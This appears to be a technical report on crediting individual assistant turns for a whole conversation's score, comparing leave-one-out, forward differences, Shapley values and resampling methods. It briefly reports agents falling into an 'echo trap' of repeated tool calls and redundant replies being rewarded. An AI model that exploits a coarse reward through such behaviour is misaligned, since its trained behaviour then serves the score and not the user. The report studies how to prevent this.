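# Crediting individual assistant turns for a conversation's score by removal, resampling and Shapley values

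## What it means to credit a turn for a conversation's score

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which of many actions caused a result that arrives only at the end. It is an old problem in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trying actions and adjusting its behaviour to get more of a numerical reward. When a chess program loses a game, for instance, the problem is to identify which of its forty moves caused the loss. The same problem arises when a whole conversation with an AI assistant gets a single score, and developers who want to improve the assistant need to know which of its replies were responsible.

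In this report, a turn is everything the assistant produces between one user message and the next, including any searches or other tool calls. The scorer gives the whole conversation a number, called the conversation score. Turn credit is the part of that score that a method assigns to one turn.

### Where the score comes from

A conversation's score can come from a person, a program or a large language model (LLM). *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) uses recorded video calls that averaged 31 minutes and 159 turns, after which the participants gave a single answer about how good or bad they had felt. In *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026), Zhao, Wen and colleagues train customer-service agents using a program that gives a score of 1 if the company's database ends up in the right state and 0 otherwise. An LLM can also read the transcript and score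 the conversation.

Much training relies on a reward model, a neural network that takes in a text and returns one number meant to predict how much people would like it. Reward models come from reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual three steps. Developers first train a language model on examples of good answers. They then show people pairs of answers, record which of each pair people prefer, and fit the reward model to those choices. Finally, they let the language model write new answers, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

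The Bradley–Terry formula turns people's choices between texts into scores. If texts A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), a person prefers A with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). This probability is 50 per cent when the scores are equal, about 73 per cent when A leads by one point, and about 88 per cent when it leads by two. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to every score would not change the probabilities. A reward model's score of 8 therefore has no meaning by itself, which is one reason to calculate turn credits from differences between scores.

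Early RLHF systems scored single answers. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to pairs of whole conversations, because a rater who sees only one reply often cannot judge it. Users normally want a direct answer, but an assistant that knows too little does better to ask for details. The rater can tell which was right only after seeing the user's reply and how the assistant uses it. In simulated lessons, where one model taught a topic to another, training on whole-conversation comparisons worked better than training that treated each turn separately. A single score for the whole conversation therefore not only saves raters' time but also captures delayed effects that turn-by-turn ratings would miss, though it does not show where in the conversation those effects began.

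### A printer that will not connect

In an invented conversation that illustrates the difficulty, a user writes that their printer will not connect. The assistant asks a clarifying question in turn 1, gives the fix in turn 2, and repeats the fix in other words in turn 3. The table shows the score the conversation would get with only some of those turns.

| Assistant turns present | Conversation score |
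|---|---|
| none | 2 |
| 1 (question) | 2 |
| 2 (fix) | 6 |
| 3 (fix, reworded) | 6 |
| 1 and 2 | 8 |
| 1 and 3 | 8 |
| 2 and 3 | 6 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 8 |

The question adds nothing by itself, since the printer still doesn't work without a fix. Either version of the fix raises the score by 4. The question adds 2 more when a fix accompanies it, because the fix then suits the user's set-up. Giving the fix twice adds no more than giving it once. Turns 2 and 3 are also interchangeable, since swapping them leaves every score the same. The intuition that the repeat deserves less credit than the original depends on the order in which they came, which the table does not record.

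These numbers assume an ideal scorer, which always gives the same conversation the same score and judges a conversation with a missing turn as accurately as a complete one. No real scorer does this, but the assumption is useful for now because it separates measurement error from the question of what to measure.

### The same score for every turn

The simplest way to train on a conversation's score is to give every turn that score. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, does nearly this. It runs the assistant several times from the same opening and subtracts the group's average score from each run's score. Most versions also divide by the spread of the scores. GRPO then applies the result, called the advantage, to every word the assistant wrote in that run. Training makes those words more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

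Suppose four runs with the printer user score 8, 8, 6 and 2. The first is the conversation above, including the repeat. The second ends after the question and the fix. The third goes straight to the fix, and in the fourth the assistant asks its question but never gives a fix. The average is 6, so the advantages are +2, +2, 0 and −4. The repeat gets +2 although it did nothing. The question gets +2 twice and −4 once, for a total of zero, although it adds two points to the score whenever a fix follows. This round of training therefore makes the assistant more likely to repeat itself but no more likely to ask the question.

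Such accidents average out over very many runs. If repeating makes no difference, then whatever the assistant does instead gets the same unearned +2, and the two pushes cancel. But this takes many runs, especially in long conversations, because the variation that other turns cause is noise when crediting any one turn, and longer conversations have more of it. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, reports that tool-using agents' runs last from 10 to more than 100 turns, so one wrong tool call at turn 3 can drag down dozens of sound actions after it. The survey estimates at one point that the signal for each action is about a hundred times worse at 100 turns than at one, but then backs off from any fixed multiplier. Avoiding a fixed multiplier is better, because the noise also depends on the baseline and on how the actions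 vary together. *AgentOPSD* (Li, 2026) observes that success in a long interaction often depends on a few decisions, and a single advantage is too coarse to pick them out.

Zhang also describes a failure that looks much like turn 3 of the printer conversation. In RAGEN, a 2025 project, agents that learned from whole-episode scores ended up repeating the same tool call, which the researchers named the "echo trap". Whole-episode scores can also penalize good turns in bad conversations. A search agent may find the right document and then answer wrongly, and *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (2026) objects that a uniform advantage gives the search the same credit as the answer.

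*Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the cleanest measurement of the damage. The paper reports training a model of 7 billion parameters on a task with two turns, a search and then an answer. When only the outcome was rewarded, the trained model made no successful searches and got no answers exactly right, compared with 5 per cent right before training. Adding rewards for good searching, but combining all the rewards into one number for both turns, raised this to 33 per cent. Giving the search turn separate credit raised it to 50 per cent. The last two runs used the same kinds of reward, so most of the 17-point difference should come from how the credit was assigned. Per-turn rewards made much less difference under Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which already spreads credit over time by training a second network to predict the reward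 from each point in a run. With PPO, they averaged 44.7 per cent over seven question sets, against 43.2 for the final reward alone.

The evidence from dialogue itself is harder to interpret. In *EIBench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to calm or win over a simulated user. A score of 0 meant that the user ended as they began, and 100 meant that the conversation went as well as realistically possible. The model started at −22.4. Training on the final score alone raised it to −4.9 and stopped helping after about 80 steps, while training with turn credit as well raised it to +22.4. But the turn credits came from the simulator's running record of the user's mood, while the plain version used only the end of that record, so the additional gain reflects both extra information and better placement of credit.

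The comparison by Zhao and colleagues has the same weakness, but they ran a check that helps with it. Their method rewards a turn if the simulated user's next reaction signals progress, such as supplying the information the assistant asked for, and penalises it if the reaction signals friction. Compared with training on the outcome only, the method raised average success across nine customer-service test sets by 5.9 percentage points for an 8-billion-parameter model and by 10.2 for a 14-billion-parameter model. As a check, they kept the same reactions but shifted each one by one turn, and the advantage over outcome-only training disappeared. This suggests that it matters which turn each reaction is matched to, though they tried the shift in only one run, with the 8-billion-parameter model.

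### Three things the question can mean

"How much did this turn matter?" can mean different things, and the answer for the same turn can depend on which one is meant. Each meaning involves a counterfactual, a conversation that might have happened instead if something in the real one had been different.

A turn's leave-one-out credit is the drop in score when that turn is removed and the rest of the conversation is scored. For turn 2 of the printer conversation, the drop is zero because turn 3 still contains the fix. This correctly shows that the conversation didn't need turn 2, but it is a strange answer to the question of what got the printer working.

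One can also ask how much lower the score would be if the assistant had given another reply that it might have given. The table has no entry for this because it records only whether turns are present or absent. Suppose that at turn 2 the assistant gives this fix nine times in ten, and the conversation then scores 8. One time in ten it gives a wrong fix, and the conversation scores 2. The average score is 7.4, so this reply scored 0.6 above average. The user badly needed the fix, but the assistant was very likely to give it anyway. A developer deciding which replies to reinforce will mostly care about the 0.6 difference.

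Crediting a turn can also mean giving it a fair share of the total. The three turns together raised the score from 2 to 8, so their shares should add up to six points. Removing turns one at a time does not produce such shares. Removing only turn 2 or only turn 3 does not lower the score, so neither turn would get the points that the fix earned. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, divides the total by averaging what each turn adds to the score over all the orders in which the turns could join the conversation.

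Zhang gives a general formula that shows how much such answers depend on choices the researcher makes. Let a be what the assistant actually did at some turn, and a′ a reference action drawn from a distribution q that the researcher picks. With R for the final score, the credit is

Δ = E[ R(conversation with a) − R(conversation with a′) ],

where E stands for the average, and both conversations start from the same state and continue under the same rules. The rules cover who carries the conversation on, for how long, and which scorer reads the result. If a′ is always an empty reply and the later turns stay as they were, Δ measures absence. If q is the assistant's own habits and the conversation runs on afresh, Δ compares the reply with its likely alternatives. A fair division combines many differences of this sort. A credit of, say, 3 is therefore incomplete until one knows what the researcher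 compared the turn with and what happened afterwards.

Zhang proves that records, however many, can fail to show even whether an action helped or hurt, and the argument also applies to a help desk. Suppose half the users are novices and half are experts, and the assistant can tell which from account details that the transcript omits. It always asks novices a clarifying question, never asks experts one, and every conversation succeeds. If novices would have failed without the question and experts would have succeeded either way, asking everyone rather than no one raises the success rate by 50 percentage points. If novices would have succeeded without the question and experts would have left in annoyance if asked, asking everyone lowers the rate by 50 points. The transcripts and scores are identical in the two cases, so someone has to try the other action to find out which is true.

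### Credit without a counterfactual

Trying the other action takes a lot of compute because conversations branch after every reply. *MICA* (2026), a paper on emotional-support dialogue, points out that comparing replies from matched histories at every turn requires a tree of runs that grows exponentially with depth. Methods that divide up the score without running or scoring any altered conversation are appealing because they avoid this.

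Equal shares are the crudest of these, and in the printer conversation they would give the repeat as much credit as the question or the fix. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* instead has an LLM divide the credit. It gives OpenAI's o3-mini the transcript and the final score, and tells it to assign a number to each of one speaker's utterances so that the numbers sum to that score. Learned decompositions fit per-turn rewards to the totals of many conversations. For example, RUDDER (2019) trains a network to predict the final score from a partial run and credits each step with the change in the prediction. Zhang counts such learned predictors and LLM judgements as proxies, which may well improve training but are not evidence of what a turn caused until someone has checked them against actual interventions.

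## Removing one turn and scoring the conversation again

Leave-one-out credit has a short formula. Let v(S) be the score of the conversation that keeps only the assistant turns in the set S, and let N be the set of all of them. The credit of turn t is then

L(t) = v(N) − v(N without t).

The forward difference builds the conversation up instead of cutting it down. It adds the turns in the order in which they came and credits each one with the change in score when it arrives:

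F(t) = v(turns 1 to t) − v(turns 1 to t − 1).

For the last turn these are the same calculation. For an earlier turn they can differ a great deal, because leave-one-out tests the turn with everything that came later in place, and the forward difference tests it before any of that exists. The scores of the printer conversation give these credits:

| Turn | Leave-one-out credit | Forward difference |
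|---|---|---|
| 1 (question) | 8 − 6 = 2 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| 2 (fix) | 8 − 8 = 0 | 8 − 2 = 6 |
| 3 (fix, reworded) | 8 − 8 = 0 | 8 − 8 = 0 |
| Sum | 2 | 6 |

Forward differences always add up to the whole rise in score, which is 6 points in this example, because each intermediate score is added once and subtracted once. Leave-one-out credits don't always add up to the whole rise, and here they total only 2 of the 6 points. A developer who cut every turn with zero leave-one-out credit would cut both copies of the fix, and the score would fall back to 2.

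### Turns that duplicate or need each other

The missing points have a simple explanation when only two turns are involved. Take turns a and b, hold the rest of the conversation fixed, and write v₀ for the score with neither, vₐ and v_b for the score with one of them, and vₐb for the score with both. Their leave-one-out credits add up to

(vₐb − v_b) + (vₐb − vₐ) = (vₐb − v₀) + (vₐb − vₐ − v_b + v₀).

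The first bracket on the right is what the pair adds. The second is how much more or less the pair adds than the two turns would add separately.

Redundant turns make the second bracket negative. With the question in place, the conversation scores v₀ = 2 without the fix or its repeat, and 8 with either or both. Removing just one of them therefore leaves the score at 8, so each gets zero credit. The pair added 6 points, and the second bracket is −6, which brings the sum of the credits to zero.

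When turns need each other, their leave-one-out credits add up to more than the rise in score. Suppose the conversation had ended after the fix, with no repeat. Removing the question would lower the score by 2 points and removing the fix would lower it by 6, which makes 8 points of credit for a rise of 6. Two points of that rise depend on having both turns, and leave-one-out credits them to each. In the extreme case, an agent needs two facts to answer a question and neither is any use alone, so the search for each fact gets credit for the entire success.

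Both problems would remain even with a perfect scorer. Forward differences avoid the double counting, but they make the credit depend on the order of the turns. The first of two redundant turns gets all the credit, and so does the last of two turns that need each other. In the table, the clarifying question therefore gets 0 points and the fix gets 6, including the 2 that the question made possible. The Shapley value addresses this by averaging over all the orders.

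Redundancy is common in real dialogues. Park, Yoon and Lim (2026) studied it in *TPBench* while testing methods that shorten long dialogues. From two public collections, SGD and MultiWOZ, they chose conversations about hotels, trains and other services in which the user changes a detail, such as the price limit for a hotel. A small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, read each dialogue and had to give the current value of that detail. They then deleted whole turns and counted how often the model was still right. As a control, they deleted irrelevant turns by the same speakers, matched as closely as possible in length and position.

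| Turns deleted | Accuracy on SGD | Accuracy on MultiWOZ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.672 | 0.801 |
| The turn with the change | 0.508 | 0.391 |
| One matched irrelevant turn | 0.672 | 0.801 |
| The turn with the change and every turn that states the new value | 0.070 | 0.019 |
| The same number of matched irrelevant turns | 0.648 | 0.811 |

Removing only the turn with the change lowered the score on SGD by 0.164, while removing all the evidence lowered it by 0.602, nearly four times as much. On MultiWOZ, removing the single turn produced about half of the full drop. The gap exists because the evidence usually appeared in more than one turn (in 106 of the 128 SGD questions and 120 of the 161 from MultiWOZ), often because the system repeated the new value back to the user. The controls rule out the explanation that a shorter dialogue is simply harder to read. However, the turn with the change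 is always the user's, and the other deleted turns come from both the user and the system, so the experiment measures how much repetition such dialogues contain, not how much any assistant turn contributed to the score.

### What takes the turn's place

Leave-one-out credit always compares the real conversation with a different one, which the experimenter has to choose, because deleting a turn doesn't simply leave a gap. When Park and colleagues deleted the user's change of request from the MultiWOZ dialogues, the model hardly ever replied that it didn't know. The share of answers giving the old value rose from 6 to 29 per cent, and to 48 per cent once all the evidence of the change was gone, because the user's earlier request still stood.

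Removing a turn means either deleting it or replacing it with neutral placeholder text. Deletion leaves two user messages in a row. A placeholder keeps the speakers alternating but is an unhelpful reply, so a scorer may mark the conversation down for the placeholder as well as for the loss of the turn. Either edit can also leave later messages referring to text that is no longer there, which lowers the score for reasons unrelated to the turn's merit.

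The user's reply is harder to deal with. Removing the assistant's question but keeping the user's answer leaves the information in the conversation, so the question may look worthless. Removing both gives the question credit for everything the user wrote in response. I expect most developers would want to remove both for clarifying questions, since their purpose is to get an answer. *InfoPO*, a 2026 paper on agents that have to ask users for missing details, gives a turn credit if the feedback it brings measurably changes what the agent does next.

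The later assistant turns can also be kept or regenerated. If they are kept, a fix that the assistant tailored to the user's printer stays tailored, even though the question that made this possible is gone. If they are regenerated, the removed turn's credit also reflects how well the assistant recovers. For example, without turn 2 of the printer conversation, the assistant would very probably give the fix at turn 3.

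In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced a single assistant turn with the word "Acknowledged", kept all the recorded user messages, and had the same model regenerate its later turns, a procedure known as replay. The conversations covered six kinds of task, including coding, mathematics and database queries, in which the user reveals the requirements bit by bit. They tested 1,440 removals in 237 conversations, all chosen because a model had done worse in them than when it received all the requirements at once.

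On average, 57.6 per cent of the removals in a conversation left the final score unchanged. But 63.7 per cent of the conversations contained at least one turn whose removal raised the score, so the assistant's own earlier replies sometimes made its result worse. This sample can't be used to estimate how often removing a turn lowers the score, because for four of the six kinds of task it included only conversations that had scored 0, and no removal can lower a score of 0.

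The same researchers also checked whether the placeholder's length matters. In 264 conversations they replaced every assistant reply before the last one, once with a single "Acknowledged" and once with the word repeated to match the original reply's length. The average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.069 with the short placeholder and by 0.068 with the long one. Length seems to matter little, though a different neutral sentence might give a different result.

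### Scoring unfinished conversations

Forward differences avoid most of these decisions because every opening stretch of a conversation really happened. However, they require a scorer that works on unfinished conversations.

An ordinary reward model can do this after a fashion. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, applied the idea to single answers and to tokens, the words and word fragments that language models read and write. A reward model normally reads an answer to the end and turns its internal state at the last token into a score. RED applies the same final step at every token, with no retraining, and credits each token with the change:

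credit of token k = R(prompt, tokens up to k) − R(prompt, tokens up to k − 1).

The credits add up to the score of the full answer minus the score of the prompt alone. In the paper's illustration, a model answers the question of whether Walt Disney was the original creator of Mickey Mouse with a full sentence beginning "Yes". Most of the credit goes to that first word because it determines whether the answer is right.

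Adding up the token credits within one assistant turn gives that turn's forward difference. In a conversation, unlike a single answer, the user's messages can also change the score. If the user writes "thanks, it's printing now", a reward model may raise its score, which credits the rise to that message instead of the fix that caused it. The assistant's forward differences add up to the whole rise only if the user's messages don't change the score, as the printer example assumes, or if each user reply counts as part of the assistant turn before it.

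Training with RED usually worked better than training with a single reward at the end of the answer. On Nectar, a question-answering dataset, a LLaMA-7B model's average reward was 3.475 with token credits and 1.455 without them. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the answers of the model trained with token credits to those of the model before reinforcement learning in 59.5 per cent of cases, compared with 33.5 per cent for the model trained without them. For summaries of Reddit posts, LLaMA-7B's average reward was almost the same with token credits (0.222) as without them (0.218).

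These gains are weak evidence that the credits are accurate. Li and colleagues added random noise to the token credits, as large as the credits' own spread within an answer, and adjusted the last token to keep the total the same. Training still went better than with a single final reward, so some of the benefit must come from getting any reward earlier, even on the wrong token. The scores themselves may also be inaccurate, since the reward model was trained on comparisons of finished answers, not on judging half-written sentences. Li and colleagues concede that token credits cannot accurately reward individual steps of reasoning.

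Researchers do not need a reward model when the correct answer to a question is known. In *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* (IGPO), Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained agents that search the web before answering. After each search, they measured the probability the agent assigned to the correct answer and rewarded the search with the increase in the logarithm of that probability. *TIPS*, a 2026 paper, uses a similar reward but takes the probability from a separate teacher model. Zhang says IGPO's main limitation is that it needs a reliable estimate of success at every turn, which many tasks do not offer.

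Credit can be misleading even when it is based on a known answer. One of IGPO's training questions was "Who is the author of Childhood?", and several authors have written a book with that title. The agent found one of them, Nathalie Sarraute, but the dataset listed someone else, so the search got a credit of −0.81. Wang and colleagues found this pattern often in their training data and think it is the main reason their method sometimes did worse than training on the outcome alone.

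### Leave-one-out credit for search agents

A forward difference can also go wrong when the answer on file is right, because a search may help only later. *LOTAPO* (Zhu, Wu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which an agent had to name the main character of *Green Eggs and Ham*. One of its searches returned a passage in which Sam-I-Am, the correct answer, keeps pressing another character to try the dish. Right after this search, the agent's average log-probability for the correct answer fell by 1.858, so the typical probability of each token in the answer dropped to less than a sixth of its earlier value. The agent then worked out which of the two characters drives the story and answered correctly. Removing the same search from the full run lowered the log-probability by 1.556, so leave-one-out counted the search as useful, whereas the forward difference had counted it as harmful.

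LOTAPO, short for Leave-One-Turn Attribution for Policy Optimization, turns this second measurement into a training signal. It takes a finished run and replaces one search turn with the placeholder [DELETE]. The agent's reasoning before the search, the query and the passages that came back all disappear together, while the other searches stay exactly as they were. The method also leaves out the agent's final reasoning and answer, which would give the game away. It then appends a fixed sentence followed by the correct answer, and computes

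s = (1/K) × the sum of log p(token k), for k from 1 to K,

where K is the number of tokens in the correct answer and p is the probability that the agent gives each one. Dividing by K keeps long answers comparable with short ones. The credit is s for the full run minus s for the run with the placeholder.

These raw credits vary widely in size, so LOTAPO rescales them. The agent answers each question five times, and the method divides every credit by the median size of the non-zero credits in those five runs. It then applies the tanh function, which maps any number to between −1 and 1. A credit equal to the median becomes 0.76, and one ten times larger becomes almost exactly 1, so no extreme value can dominate. Finally, LOTAPO subtracts the average of the resulting values over all the searches in the five runs and divides by their spread.

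When most searches did harm, subtracting the average can give positive credit to one that made no difference. In one of the paper's examples, a search with a raw credit of zero ended up at +0.55. LOTAPO therefore adds a sign gate, which sets the credit to zero unless the raw and rescaled values have the same sign. Training then uses the remaining credits alongside the score for the final answer.

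For the main comparison, Zhu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 80,000 questions. The model could search a local copy of Wikipedia up to three times per question. They tested it on seven question sets, three of which were not used in training, and counted an answer as right only if it matched the reference, ignoring details such as capitals and punctuation. On average, LOTAPO answered 32.6% of questions correctly, compared with 27.3% for their re-run of IGPO and 26.3% for the best method that rewarded only the outcome. LOTAPO came first on all seven sets. A training step took only slightly longer with LOTAPO (198 seconds) than with IGPO (196) or outcome rewards alone (191).

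It would be easy to read the gap of 0.053 as the advantage of leave-one-out credit over forward differences, but the two methods also differ in the gate. The paper separates these by testing all four combinations:

| Average exact match | Without sign gate | With sign gate |
|---|---|---|
| Forward difference (IGPO) | 0.273 | 0.282 |
| Leave-one-out (LOTAPO) | 0.285 | 0.326 |

Changing only the kind of credit raised average accuracy by 0.012. The paper gives no error bars for these averages, so a difference of that size could be chance. Accuracy rose by 0.034 to 0.040 on three of the four sets whose questions require combining several facts, as one would expect if leave-one-out is better at recognising early evidence, but it fell from 0.252 to 0.200 on the fourth, Bamboogle.

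Most of the improvement appears only when leave-one-out and the gate are used together, and it isn't clear why. The paper's explanation is that the gate stops training from pushing against the raw credit. That would apply equally to forward differences, but the gate added only 0.009 to forward differences, compared with 0.041 to leave-one-out. On one dataset, HotpotQA, leave-one-out did slightly better without the gate (0.342 against 0.338).

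The re-run also differs from IGPO as Wang and colleagues used it. They allowed up to ten turns, searched with Google, and measured overlap with the correct answer instead of exact matches, so their average of 48.9 out of 100 for a model of the same size is not comparable with 0.273. They also trained each search on its own reward plus all the later ones, which gives an early search some credit if its evidence helps later. How the two methods would compare on longer runs remains open.

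Longer runs could also contain more redundant turns. If two searches return the same passage, removing either one changes little, so LOTAPO gives both a credit near zero even when the answer depends heavily on that passage. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores such interactions and that they did not test how the placeholder affects the coherence of the remaining turns.

A larger obstacle to using LOTAPO in ordinary conversation is that it scores a run by the probability of a known correct answer, and a request for advice or help with a letter has no such answer. A reward model or an LLM judge would have to provide the score instead, which would add noise. The closest test on open conversation is in *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (Subramanian, Islam and Khan, 2026), which removed user turns from conversations that had become unsafe. The turns a safety classifier depended on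 most matched those that human annotators considered essential in 70.9 per cent of cases, compared with 34.8 per cent for random choice and 99.1 per cent for a model trained to find the essential turns.

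## Replacing or resampling a turn and letting the conversation continue

If a turn is deleted but everything after it is kept, the assistant's later turns still read as if it had written the deleted one. A second kind of counterfactual avoids this by replacing the turn with another reply and regenerating the rest of the conversation. Each run from a chosen point to the end is called a continuation. A reply's credit is the average score of its continuations minus the average score of its replacement's continuations.

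This method averages scores over several runs because the assistant and the user may write something different each time. The scorer only has to score finished conversations, whereas forward differences require scores for unfinished ones. The researcher still has to decide what to replace the turn with and who writes the user's later messages.

### What to put in the turn's place

In turn 2 of the printer conversation, the assistant gave the fix, and the final score was 8. Suppose that if we replaced this turn with a neutral "Acknowledged", the assistant would give the fix one turn later and the score would still reach 8. A support expert's reply might also stop the fault from coming back and raise the score to 9. If we resample the turn from the assistant, it gives the fix nine times in ten, as before, and otherwise gives a wrong one, which leads to a score of 2.

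| Replacement for turn 2 | Average score with the replacement | Credit of the actual reply |
|---|---|---|
| "Acknowledged" | 8 | 0 |
| The expert's better reply | 9 | −1 |
| The assistant's own possible replies | 7.4 | 0.6 |

Replacing a turn with neutral filler shows whether the conversation needed a useful reply at that point, given what the assistant would do later. It doesn't measure the original reply's quality well, because an assistant wouldn't realistically answer a printer question with "Acknowledged".

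Replacing a turn with a better reply measures how far the assistant fell short, which is useful for repairing failures. CausalFlow (Li et al.) changes single steps of an agent's run to find the ones that caused a failure and to build a minimal repair. But the credit depends on who wrote the better reply, and a good turn can receive negative credit.

Only comparing this reply with the assistant's own other replies shows whether it was better than usual, which matters most for training. The drawback is that the credit depends on the assistant as well as the reply. If the assistant gave the right fix only half the time, the average score would be 5 and the same reply would earn 3 points, but it would earn nothing if the assistant always gave the fix.

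### Resampling from the same opening

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) brought this last comparison to language model training. The idea came from TRPO, a 2015 reinforcement learning algorithm whose "vine" variant ran several continuations from points along a recorded run. Returning to an earlier point is hard with a robot because someone would have to put everything back as it was, but a language model only has to reread the text up to that point.

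VinePPO credits the steps of a solution to a mathematics problem. It values any point in the solution by finishing the solution K times from there, usually nine, and averaging the final scores:

V(point) = (1/K) × the sum of the K final scores

credit of a step = V(just after the step) − V(just before the step).

This is a forward difference that uses actual outcomes instead of a scorer's estimates for unfinished text. The continuations that start before the step serve as the baseline, so the step is compared with what the model would usually write in its place. Most steps made little or no difference to the chance of a right answer.

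To check these values, Kazemnejad and colleagues ran 256 continuations from each point and treated their average as the true value. Throughout training, 70 to 90 per cent of VinePPO's estimates were within 0.05 of that average. The value network that PPO trains for the same purpose started lower and reached only 65 per cent. When the researchers sampled five possible next steps, the one the network rated highest was the best at close to the rate of chance for most of training. VinePPO's extra continuations made each round of training up to five times slower, but it reached PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time PPO took with a model of 1.1 billion parameters, and about two-thirds with one of 7 billion.

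### C3 and the trace as the state

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, apply the same idea to whole messages, which brings it closer to crediting turns. Their method is C3, short for credit assignment by counterfactual continuation. It works on teams of language-model agents that solve mathematics problems by passing messages to each other. In the simplest team, a Reasoner writes a plan, an Actor writes the solution, and a program gives a score of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. To credit the plan, C3 takes four steps:

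1. Restore the prefix, which is the record of everything before the plan.
2. Draw n alternative plans from the same Reasoner at that point.
3. Continue the run to its end c times after each alternative, and average the final scores.
4. Subtract from each alternative's average the mean of the others' averages.

If R₁ to R_c are the final scores after alternative j, then

Q(j) = (1/c) × (R₁ + … + R_c)

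A(j) = Q(j) − (the sum of Q(k) over all the other alternatives k) / (n − 1).

A(j) is the credit. When some alternatives get more continuations than others, the mean in the second formula gives them proportionally more weight.

Suppose that four draws of turn 2 in the printer conversation produce three right fixes and a wrong one, with average scores of 8, 8, 8 and 2. Each right fix gets 8 − 6 = 2 points, and the wrong fix gets 2 − 8 = −6. These credits would differ with another set of draws. In 73 per cent of cases, the three replies drawn alongside a right fix are also right fixes, and its credit is 0. Over many repetitions, however, the credit of a right fix averages 0.6, the same as in the table of replacements. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning that single results may be far off but not in any consistent direction. Each reply is left out of its own baseline because, with four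 draws, including it would shrink every credit by a quarter.

Chen and colleagues prove that C3 is unbiased under certain conditions. The alternatives must be independent draws from the agent's own distribution, and the continuations of different alternatives must be independent of each other. The number of continuations must not depend on how the earlier ones turned out. The most demanding condition is the one in the paper's title. For every message a that C3 inserts,

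P(what follows and its score | a, the record so far) = P(what follows and its score | a, the full state),

where the full state is everything that affects what happens next. In other words, knowing more than the record would not change the odds. This holds by construction in these teams, because each agent reads only the problem, fixed instructions and recorded messages.

Other systems have to record tool results, memory and decisions about which agent speaks next, and restore them before each continuation. Redrawing a random element from its real distribution adds noise but no bias. If anything that affects the outcome stays hidden, the guarantee no longer applies. Zhang's survey describes C3 as replacing a turn with a default and having a language model approximate what would have followed, but the current version of the C3 paper samples actual alternative turns and continues the conversation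 from each one to the end.

Continuations take a lot of compute, so Chen and colleagues tested whether a critic, a network that predicts the score from the text, could replace them. They collected 500 points at which the Reasoner writes its plan, with four alternative plans at each point and four continuations per plan. They trained the critic on 400 of these points. On the other 100, they ran 16 new continuations per plan to get a reference ranking of the four plans. They then measured the rank correlation between each method's ranking and the reference, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

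| Ranking compared with the 16-continuation reference | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Critic | 0.29 |
| C3 with 4 continuations per plan | 0.69 |
| A second set of 16 continuations per plan | 0.73 |

The last row shows how closely the reference agrees with a repeat of itself, which is about the best any method could score on this test. C3 came close to that level. Training the critic on up to four times as much data did not close the gap.

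The critic in this comparison was a small network that read at most 1,024 tokens, and a stronger one might do better. The scores for C3 and the critic cover only the 79 points where both methods and the reference could rank the plans, which excludes cases such as problems the team solves whichever plan it gets. The rankings are for a team of two, and they became much less repeatable in longer chains of agents.

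C3 also improved training. Chen and colleagues trained the two-agent team, built on the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B, five times with each of three methods. Every method produced eight final answers per problem. C3 generated two plans and four solutions for each plan, while the other two methods made eight separate attempts. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, C3 scored 82.8 per cent. MAGRPO, which gives every message in a run the same credit, scored 74.5, and MAPPO, which uses a critic, scored 69.3. The scores were much closer on two easier problem sets, where there was little room to improve.

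The 8-point lead depends on a tight limit of 512 tokens per message. In a test with a limit of 2,048 tokens, the untrained model scored 88.5 on MATH500. C3 raised this to 89.5 and MAPPO to 88.9, while MAGRPO had reached 89.0 before its training broke down. Much of the larger gain at 512 tokens may therefore have come from learning to fit a solution into the limit. That is still a real improvement, and C3 produced more of it than the other methods did, but it is narrower than an improvement in mathematical reasoning.

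### Choosing where to branch

Running alternatives at every turn wastes computation on turns that have little effect on the score. *TreeHCA* (Mukherjee, Carleton and colleagues, 2026) branches only at turns that look harmful. It trains agents that search Wikipedia to answer questions with known answers. After several complete runs, it measures how each turn changed the average log-probability that the agent gives to the right answer, as IGPO does. It then branches from just before the turns with the largest drops.

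At each of these points, the agent writes several new replies and runs their searches. TreeHCA scores the results in the same way, picks one at random, favoring higher scores, and continues only that one to the end. It keeps the original run for comparison.

This preference would distort the credits if nothing corrected for it, because good alternatives would appear more often than the agent really produces them. Suppose that one new reply triples the typical probability of each token in the right answer and another leaves it unchanged. TreeHCA picks the first three times in four. If the first then counts for 2/3 and the second for 2, their average contribution is

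3/4 × 2/3 × (first outcome) + 1/4 × 2 × (second outcome) = 1/2 × (first outcome) + 1/2 × (second outcome),

which is what picking them equally often would have given. TreeHCA uses weights of this kind, in inverse proportion to the scores, to average outcomes back from the ends of the runs to the turns where they branched. The correction is only approximate in practice, because the same weights also apply to the original turn, which the method did not pick in this way.

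With a 3-billion-parameter model, TreeHCA answered 44.9 per cent of questions correctly across seven question sets, compared with 43.6 for IGPO and 44.3 for the next best method. The evidence that its choice of turns caused the improvement is weaker. On one set, HotpotQA, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 51.8 when it branched where the answer had become less likely, 51.2 when it branched where the model was most uncertain, and 49.0 when it branched at random. These figures each come from one training run, and TreeHCA's HotpotQA results had a standard deviation of 2.3 points over three runs.

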